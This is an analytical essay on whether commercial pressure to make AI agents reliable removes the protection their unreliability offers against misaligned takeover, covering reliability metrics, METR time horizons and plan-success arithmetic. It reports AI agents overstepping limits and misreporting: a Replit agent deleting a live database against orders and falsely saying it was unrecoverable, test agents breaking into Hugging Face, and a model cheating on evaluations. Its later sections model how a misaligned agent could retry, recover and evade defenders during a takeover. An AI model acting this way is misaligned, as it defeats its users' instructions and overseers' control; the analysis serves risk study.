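# Will commercial pressure to make AI agents reliable remove the protection their unreliability gives?

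## The argument and its premises

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Companies now sell agents that write software, answer customers and handle documents. These agents still fail in ways their developers cannot predict, which costs the developers money because few customers will trust an agent to do important work unsupervised. Some writers on AI risk think these failures also keep people safe, because an agent that cannot finish a long piece of ordinary work without a serious mistake is unlikely to carry out a long plan against its owners. If both points are right, developers have good reason to make agents reliable, and in doing so they may remove a protection that nobody designed or has a financial reason to keep.

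One well-documented failure shows both sides. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with the agent on Replit, an online coding platform. He had ordered a freeze on all code changes and, by SaaStr's account, repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database, with its 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it himself, Fortune (2025) reported. (The OECD's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), wrongly describes the loss as permanent.) The deletion has become a standard example. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites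 it alongside an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice.

Replit kept Lemkin as a customer but lost some of the work he might have given it. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and had his staff work over the weekend to separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin praised the changes and, according to SFist (2025), planned to keep using the product. But he had asked in public how anyone could use such a tool in production, and SaaStr later advised other firms to keep coding agents to prototypes and non-critical applications. A firm that takes this advice still pays for an agent, but it buys less of the agent's work and keeps paying people to check the results.

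Suppose the agent had been pursuing an aim of its own, such as copying the records out and keeping a hidden way back into the system. It would have needed to act for days without attracting attention. This agent destroyed the database it was working on, against orders, and told its user something that he could disprove by trying it. A system that fails like this would probably expose a secret plan early. But the protection is narrow, because unreliability caused the deletion and may prevent only harm that needs a great many correct steps in a row.

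### The terms

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, retries and instructions. A developer can fix a failure in either one, for example by training the model not to delete databases or by giving it no access to them.

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent does it, and how bad its failures are. An agent that completes a task in 80% of its runs has the capability, but Skorburg (2026) calculates in *Will AI Harm Us?* that it will complete four runs in a row only about 41% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues stress that a very capable system may be unreliable and that a modest one may be dependable within its range. In the 15 models they tested, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

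Misaligned AI acts against the intent of its developer or user. This definition comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Unlike misuse, misalignment does not require anyone with bad intentions. Takeover means that AI systems gain power against people's will and people cannot take it back. This is narrower than "loss of control" in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which also covers AI causing mass harm to people. Protective unreliability is the degree to which an agent's failures would stop a harmful plan it might pursue.

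### The six premises

The argument that commercial pressure will wear this protection away needs all of the following.

1. Unreliability now limits what a misaligned agent could do.
2. The same unreliability limits what developers can earn from agents.
3. Developers therefore work on reliability, and the work succeeds.
4. The improvement lies in the model itself, and not only in checks around it.
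5. The reliability gained on paid work carries over to what a takeover needs.
6. It arrives no later than the other abilities a takeover needs, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or winning influence over officials.

If all six premises hold, agents will be reliable by the time they can do everything else a takeover would require. That would remove one obstacle to a takeover, but it would not mean that any agent will be misaligned or that a takeover would succeed against human resistance. The argument does not assume that anyone is reckless. A developer that stops an agent from deleting databases is doing what its customers want, and most safety researchers would want it too.

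That last point leads to the main counter-claim, that the same training makes agents easier to control. Much of what Lemkin wanted from Replit's agent was for it to stop when told to, ask before running a destructive command, and report correctly what had happened. Rabanser and colleagues count compliance with such constraints as part of reliability, along with an agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection will also favour controllable systems. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying, and that organisations will trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has performed well on lesser ones. In their view, a system that took its instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail at the earlier stage.

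The trouble is that a system could behave well until it has enough power and then behave badly, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Such a system would pass every commercial test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to help detect it as well as cause it. People who expect AI to far exceed human ability doubt that any test would catch such a system.

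### Who leans which way

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. One reason is that reliability improves slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers cannot let a system learn by making millions of them. Each round of improvement has to wait for data from cautious use. Self-driving cars took over two decades to go through this process. In *New Paper*, the post that introduced the reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and likewise for each further step. Nathan Witkin is even more doubtful. In Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, he argues that recent gains have come mostly from training on tasks with automatic checks, and that most office work has no such checks.

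In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly abilities such as hacking could improve. They still hold that the "rogue" agents were discovered while far from able to do serious harm. But their admission weakens the argument from selection. Buyers can reject a product that nobody can control, but these agents had no buyers because they were still being tested.

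Some forecasters, by contrast, expect the gap to close fast. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its forecasters think AI will begin to improve itself, and that this loop will end with systems that can overcome the limits the slower view relies on. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has also come to expect faster progress. In March, she found her January forecasts for the whole year already too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, she read a METR investigation as showing that AI had roughly doubled the pace of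 progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, and warned that the speed-up could compound (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Most of this evidence concerns capability rather than reliability. The measure that surprised Cotra in March was the length of software task, in human expert time, that a model completes about half the time. Few buyers would accept an agent that fails that often. Ryan Greenblatt, who is not a sceptic about AI progress, expected reliability to stay far behind capability. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks worth years of human work, but that at 90% reliability the figure would be more like hours or days. Faster research closes this gap only if AI researchers can solve reliability along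 with the other problems, as the AI Futures Project expects.

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps share several premises, which members of both set out in a 2025 Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that in 2029 AI might still fail at booking a flight. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI able to do virtually everything the best humans can, would by definition match those humans in reliability. The *AI 2027* team expected everyday flaws like the failed booking to disappear probably within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer. The main source of this disagreement is AI self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) keeps to the slower view "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern.

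### If a premise fails

Unreliability might not hold a misaligned agent back at all. An agent can retry, and one copy out of a thousand can get through even if the rest fail. In that case there is no protection for commercial pressure to remove, and safety already depends on other things, such as human defences or the agents' lack of skill. The Hugging Face break-in counts in favour of this view because error-prone agents did get in, but they were also bad at hiding their traces, which counts against it.

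If unreliability cost developers little, they would have no special reason to hurry to fix it, and any loss of protection would be a side effect of general progress. Customers do buy imperfect agents. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) described an explosion in the use of coding agents, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used revenue as one way to forecast the automation of coding. But a programmer can test code by running it, and many other buyers have no test that easy. Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people.

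Developers might also try to make agents reliable and fail, in which case the lost revenue and the protection would both persist, roughly as Witkin expects. But Skorburg, who says he isn't worried about sudden takeover, thinks the reliability gap contributes to a slower risk, in which many smaller failures weaken society and people hand over work to AI in ways they cannot easily reverse.

Replit's repair shows that a developer can sell a reliable product without making the model itself reliable. The company restricted the agent to development databases by default, made changes easier to undo and added a planning-only mode. SaaStr judged that separating the databases would have prevented the loss entirely, but doubted that the changes enforced a code freeze. If most developers took this approach, customers would get dependable products built on erratic models, and a misaligned agent would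 become unreliable again once it acted outside its scaffold. Commercial success would then leave the protection in place for as long as the agent could not build or borrow a scaffold of its own.

Reliability at one kind of task may also not carry over to others. An agent could learn to fix bugs without error and remain hopeless at the tasks in Skorburg's takeover scenarios, such as running a criminal enterprise for months without getting caught. Customers do not pay for those abilities. Skorburg believes the measurements so far show reliability improving slowly in the areas that matter for takeover. But the benchmarks he cites test tax work, office projects and tasks with missing information. They support the claim that reliability comes slowly outside mathematics and coding, and are much weaker evidence about takeover itself.

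The protection then depends on whether reliability arrives after the other abilities a takeover requires. If it does, there would be a period in which agents could manage each part of a takeover but still fail at the whole. Failed attempts would alarm people while there was time to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan interpret the incidents of 2026 in much this way, citing the fierce public reaction to fairly small harms. If AI researchers instead deliver reliability and the other missing abilities within months of each other, as a rapid loop of self-improvement might allow, there would be almost no warning period.

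## What reliability means and how it is measured

Researchers mostly measure the reliability of AI agents in two ways. Rabanser and colleagues run an agent on the same task several times, with and without small disturbances, and score how much its behaviour varies. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent fails too often. Neither group designed its measure to show how much failures would hinder a misaligned agent, so a poor score on either does not necessarily mean that an agent is safer.

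### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to know how a system fails as well as how often. Consistency means an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness means it still works when conditions change, such as when a tool times out or a request is worded differently. Predictability means it can estimate how likely it is to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, means its failures do little damage. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

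To measure outcome consistency, they run each task five times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The score is:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The variance peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that solves a task in four of five runs has p = 0.8, so it scores 0.6² = 0.36. An agent that solves it in three of five scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are perfectly consistent. An agent that can never break into a bank's network therefore scores 1 on that task, even though the bank is safe from it.

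Five runs also easily miss rare failures, which matter most to a buyer who wants to stop checking the work. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will pass all five runs about 59% of the time, and the formula will then give it a score of 1.

Other consistency metrics compare an agent's runs by the mix of actions it takes, their order, and the time and money it spends. An agent might book the right flight every time but use a different series of database calls on each run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such variety may be welcome in open-ended creative work, but say it makes an agent harder to audit.

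The robustness scores are ratios:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, with a ceiling of 1

To measure fault robustness, the researchers make tools, logins and interfaces fail with a probability of 0.2. An agent whose accuracy falls from 70% to 56% under these failures has a fault robustness of 0.8. A much weaker agent that solves 20% of tasks with or without them scores 1. To measure prompt robustness, the researchers have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each task.

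For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. Its answer is c, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if it did succeed and 0 if it did not. Their main score is a version of the Brier score, a standard way of grading probability forecasts:

Brier score = 1 − average over all tasks of (c − y)²

An agent that solves eight tasks out of ten scores 0.83 if it states a confidence of 0.9 every time. If it states 0.8 every time, its confidence matches its success rate, but its score rises only to 0.84 because it is equally confident in its successes and its failures. If it states 0.95 for the eight tasks it solved and 0.2 for the two it failed, it scores 0.99. The researchers also measure calibration (confidence that matches the success rate) and discrimination (higher confidence on successes than on failures) separately. Discrimination is valuable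 to buyers because it lets them check only the doubtful work, but it would also help a misaligned agent decide whether to attempt something risky.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the breaches are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A language model rates each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1) in severity. Ten medium violations in 100 tasks give a safety score of 0.95, and so do five high ones. One deleted production database in 100 otherwise clean tasks gives 0.99. Because a single disaster like this barely lowers an average, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

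They test agents against accidents and ordinary variation but not against opponents. This limits what the scores can show about takeover, because an agent trying to seize power would face people trying to stop it. They also warn that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing goals its user never intended.

### One success in eight, or eight in eight

The same success rate can look excellent or poor depending on how many runs have to succeed. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do. Rabanser and colleagues credit the use of pass^k to the 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues that introduced τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then:

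pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with p = 0.9 is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs (pass@8), because the chance that it fails every time is one in a hundred million. The chance that it succeeds in all eight (pass^8) is only 43%. For a weaker agent with p = 0.3, pass@8 is still 94%, while pass^8 is about one in 15,000.

A firm that lets an agent issue refunds cares about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because every customer has to get the right amount. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, matters for a harmful act that an agent can retry unnoticed.

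Retrying helps only when failures are due to chance. Suppose agents A and B each succeed in half of all their runs. A solves half the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while B has a 50% chance on every task in every run. Over eight runs per task, A's pass@8 and pass^8 are both 50% and B's are 99.6% and 0.4%, a difference that doesn't appear in their average success rates. More attempts won't help A, because it lacks the ability to solve the remaining tasks. B is inconsistent, so anyone who can retry and recognise a success will get nearly every task solved.

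### How METR builds a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and has since enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. When it has no usable human times, most often for long tasks, it relies on an expert's estimate. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks it puts at eight hours or more.

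METR then runs each agent on each task several times, currently six, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR fits for each model. The number β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is five hours, the 80% horizon is 75 minutes when β is 1 and about 47 minutes when β is 0.75.

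Both horizons therefore come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, and the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. As a result, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve, as METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the method's limits.

Buyers would often want the 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one. Very few tasks are easy enough for an agent to succeed 99% of the time, and those that are would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. It would also need far fewer than 1% of them to be broken or unfairly marked. If such errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

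A 50% horizon doesn't show how reliably an agent does any single task. An agent with a two-hour horizon might solve every two-hour task half the time, like agent B, or half of them every time, like agent A. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results between these two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. At the time, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, in the middle of this range, and it later raised the estimate using its enlarged task suite. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

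So most of GPT-5's failures at this length came from inability to do the task. Its outcome-consistency score on these tasks would be at least two-thirds, even though it fails about half its runs. Retrying would raise the share of tasks it solves from half to about two-thirds at most. A harmful plan that needed a task from the remaining third could not succeed without a more capable model or a better scaffold.

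Other AIs show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They calculated that if runs were independent and only a task's length mattered, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Much of what looks like chance in a success rate therefore comes from fixed differences in which tasks a given AI can do. This is encouraging for a buyer who can find out which tasks those are. It also means that the 80% horizon is a poor measure of consistency, because the horizon rises both when a model learns to do more kinds of task and when it makes fewer mistakes on familiar ones.

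### A half-life for agents

A 2025 paper by Toby Ord of Oxford University, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by how long a human would take, and any failure ruins the task, then its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is then its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

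The model has only one adjustable number, so it fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. This ratio is 0.322 for 80%, about one-seventh for 90%, and about one-seventieth for 99%. Ord tested this on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. He considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.322, given the noise in the data. He took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

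Later models fit much less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for six of them, using METR's data file as of October 2026. Its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 agree with a March note by METR (2026) on its statistical choices, which gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. In January, METR published a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but it later corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by varying amounts. The predictions below multiply each 50% horizon by 0.322.

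| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
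| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

Ord's model overestimates the 80% horizon for all six models. Its prediction is about twice METR's figure for Opus 4.5 and more than three times METR's figure for Opus 4.6. But the uncertainty is large. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes Ord's prediction of 95 minutes. The six results are also not independent, because every model took the same tasks.

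Part of the misfit comes from METR's curve. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The curve doesn't allow for such failures, so fitting it to them makes it flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although its record was now strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

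Errors in the estimated task lengths distort the curve in the same direction. METR tried to correct for them using four different curves, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 was between 0.17 and 0.20 each time. The 0.10 in the table is therefore probably too low, but the corrected ratios are still well below 0.32.

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate, convinced by Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data. Hamilton (2026) fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. The curve adds one number to Ord's model, k, which determines whether the failure rate rises or falls as a task goes on. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1, as Hamilton found for every AI model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts the typical value at about 0.6, which implies an 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon.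 For Opus 4.5 this gives 44 minutes, close to METR's 49, but the agreement is not independent confirmation because Hamilton and METR fitted the same results.

Hamilton and Ord compared tasks of different lengths and inferred that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. METR records only whether a run succeeded in the end, so these analyses did not observe agents making fewer errors as they worked. The pattern could also arise because some tasks are harder per minute than others, as Ord had already noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have one of 25 hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. The combined 50% horizon is then about 3 hours 27 minutes and the 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. The overall failure rate falls because the hard tasks mostly fail early and leave the easy ones, although no agent becomes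 more reliable as it works.

GPT-5's split into tasks it always solves and tasks it never solves makes this explanation plausible, as does the 83% of unanimous runs. The explanation also affects how to interpret k as evidence of error recovery. Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for the humans in METR's data and suggested that people are better than agents at correcting their mistakes. That may be true, but a group of people with different skills would produce a low k even if none of them corrected any mistakes.

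The choice of curve matters a good deal for protection, because a takeover would be a far longer task than any in METR's suite. For a task ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, Ord's original model gives about one chance in a thousand of success, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives one in sixteen, and METR's curve, with the slope that fits Opus 4.5, gives about one in seven. Yet Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, each doing better on seven models. Curves are also hard to tell apart outside METR's suite. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI on a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles, an exponential decay and METR's curve ranked the models much alike and gave horizons of similar size. The curves also differ for very short tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth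 of the one METR's curve implies.

### What human time leaves out

All these curves rest on the assumption that a task's length in human time translates smoothly into its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by keeping METR's general approach but estimating from the data how human time converts into AI difficulty, with one conversion for all 26 AIs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and that outside that range it grows roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold and the two gains look equal on METR's chart.

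This flat stretch is another problem for the assumption of a constant failure rate per human minute. On Ord's original model, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only about 21% of thirty-minute tasks. If the two kinds of task are nearly equal in difficulty, it should do almost as well on the thirty-minute tasks as on the two-minute ones.

The new curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better, by all twelve of the measures Nguyen and Fithian used, than a straight-line version of METR's method that METR had found to predict best. Most of the improvement comes from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the critique leaves the figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 roughly unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated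 each AI's general ability without converting it into human time, and rescaled the result, it matched METR's chart almost exactly.

Nguyen and Fithian's warning about longer tasks is more serious here. METR's suite has no task above 30 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same pace beyond that point. It could level off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or it could climb steeply. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon for software work therefore gives little idea of how long an agent could keep up a campaign of fraud or political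 persuasion.

It has also become unclear what counts as success. Metavert reports that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours with the cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs left out, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR endorsed none of the three figures. A buyer would want the strictest one, since a faked result is worse than none. But that figure could be too reassuring to someone worried about takeover, because getting around a test takes skill that a misaligned agent could use.

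## How unreliability could hold back a misaligned AI

Suppose a misaligned agent has a secret plan with 100 steps, and any failed step ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the plan succeeds with probability p^100. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would look competent to anyone who watched it for ten minutes, but its plan would succeed only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, the plan would succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it would succeed 90% of the time.

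This arithmetic is the core of the first premise, that unreliability now limits what a misaligned agent could do. It leaves out the agent's ability to repair mistakes and try again, as well as the people who might notice.

### Recovering from mistakes

If the agent repairs a share r of its slips, the chance becomes:

chance of success = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^100

On a 100-step task, an agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 90% of its mistakes succeeds about 61% of the time. Without repairs, it would succeed only about 0.6% of the time, and it would have to get 99.5% of steps right to reach 61%.

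In this formula, repairing nine in ten mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Recovery matters more in practice, because an agent often has several chances to make a repair before the mistake does any damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this with a three-state model. At each step, a run without an error may develop one, and a run with an error may recover or collapse. In the paper's illustration, an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ending the run. Half of all errors end in failure if the agent has a 5% chance per step of repairing them, but only one in eleven do if that chance is 50%.

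Researchers have begun to measure how often agents recover from their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a stronger model to judge Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of multi-step tool use. The small model made errors in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other, and it repaired about 19% of its faulty steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks. On desktop computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. The table applies these recovery rates to the 100-step plan, assuming 95% accuracy on each step.

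| Share of slips repaired | Source of the rate | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No recovery | 0.6% |
| 19% | Qwen3-8B, *ReflectPO* | 1.6% |
| 33% | Agents on web tasks, *When to Intervene?* | 3% |
| 46% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *When to Intervene?* | 6% |
| 66% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, *When to Intervene?* | 18% |
| 90% | Assumed | 61% |
| 99% | Assumed | 95% |

The rates come from different tasks and different ways of counting errors, so the last column shows only how sensitive the plan is to recovery. Raising the recovery rate from 46% to 66% triples the plan's chance of success, even though the agent makes just as many errors.

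These recoveries all happened on ordinary tasks, where the computer often reports errors. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected building site, often after much trial and error. They did much worse when nothing alerted them to a problem, forgetting details they had read earlier or leaving out the last steps of a job. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents make mistakes no more often on long tasks than on short ones, but fail the long ones because they rarely catch an early mistake.

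An agent carrying out a secret plan would get few error messages about its most important mistakes. A coding agent sees its program crash, but an agent hiding from a security team isn't told when someone on the team reads its logs. The rate at which today's agents recover from mistakes in paid work therefore probably overstates how well they could repair a secret plan.

Real steps are also not independent. One mistake can spoil the agent's later reasoning, which lowers the chance of success below p^100, while whatever made a run begin well may also keep it going well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the failure rate rises as a run goes on and that performance can collapse within sixteen steps when the agent directs itself. Hamilton's fits to METR's data suggested a falling rate, but they compare different tasks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that settling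 the question requires repeated runs of the same task.

### Trying again

An agent with a poor chance of success can make up for it by trying many times. If each attempt has a 10% chance, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 88% of the time. But this assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the agent.

Suppose instead that each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then stop the agent for good. The agent reaches a second attempt only if the first one fails and nobody notices, which happens 45% of the time. It reaches a third with probability 0.45², and so on. The total chance of success is about 18%, and almost all of it comes from the first five attempts. Even with unlimited attempts, the total never exceeds:

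total chance = s ÷ [1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)]

An agent's chance of eventually succeeding depends on s, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and d, the chance that a failure leads defenders to stop it. If s is 1% and d is 50%, the agent has about a 2% chance of succeeding, even if it keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped. If d is also 1%, that chance is about 50%.

The protection therefore comes from unreliability and detection together. An agent that fails 99 times out of 100 is still dangerous if nobody looks at the failures, or if people look and treat them as bugs. Many failures would also be hard to notice. An agent that forgets its secret plan halfway through and goes back to its assigned work leaves little evidence and can start again later. A failed break-in that trips an alarm is much more useful to defenders.

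To stop an agent "for good", defenders would also have to deal with every copy of the model, including copies they don't control, and close the weakness it tried to exploit. If they only restart the agent, d is close to zero even when they notice every failure.

### What a takeover would ask of an agent

In an essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to list the conditions an AI would have to meet before it sought power against people's wishes. One is that the AI cares about results far enough ahead for power to be worth having. Another is "adequate execution coherence", which means that the AI sticks to the plan it has chosen. He compares failing this condition to resolving to go to the gym every day and then not going. He thinks current agents already have a weak form of execution coherence, and he expects developers to strengthen it because an agent also needs it to run a week-long coding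 project for a customer.

Carlsmith adds that going rogue must make sense from the AI's own point of view. His example is an employee who is considering stealing $10 million from her company and thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. She weighs the money against her current job, her scruples and how much she would hate being caught. Unreliability lowers the odds. An agent with a 0.6% chance of success and a strong aversion to failure would do better to keep working, so unreliability could deter an attempt as well as defeat one. But deterrence works only if the agent knows how unreliable it is, because an overconfident agent would go ahead and probably fail.

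Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) describes a takeover by AIs no smarter than people. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. These AIs would mostly behave well while people gave them more work and more control, and would avoid isolated, hopeless attacks. They would then need a safe base, which they might get by recruiting human allies to rent property or by faking records on a company's servers.

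This scenario bears on the 100-step plan because most of the plan's steps are ordinary paid work. An agent that gets a spreadsheet wrong while waiting for its chance can redo it like any other worker. Suppose only 10 of the 100 steps are irreversible and the agent can repeat the other 90 until they work. An agent with a 95% success rate per step would then complete the plan 60% of the time, or 77% of the time if only five steps were irreversible. If a takeover has few irreversible steps, unreliability protects much less than the first calculation implied.

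But more copies make a plan harder to keep secret, because every copy has to keep the secret throughout the wait. If 1,000 copies know of a plan and each has a 0.5% chance of giving it away, the chance that none does is below 1%. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs have human-like planning ability and can coordinate with each other, so his argument is about what such AIs could do once they were dependable. It is a much weaker account of AIs that forget instructions and misreport their work.

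### Random mistakes or consistent ones

Researchers have asked whether AI failures resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that the usual fear of misaligned AI assumes a superintelligent system will also be extremely coherent, meaning it consistently pursues one goal. People are intelligent but often incoherent. In a survey, one group ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

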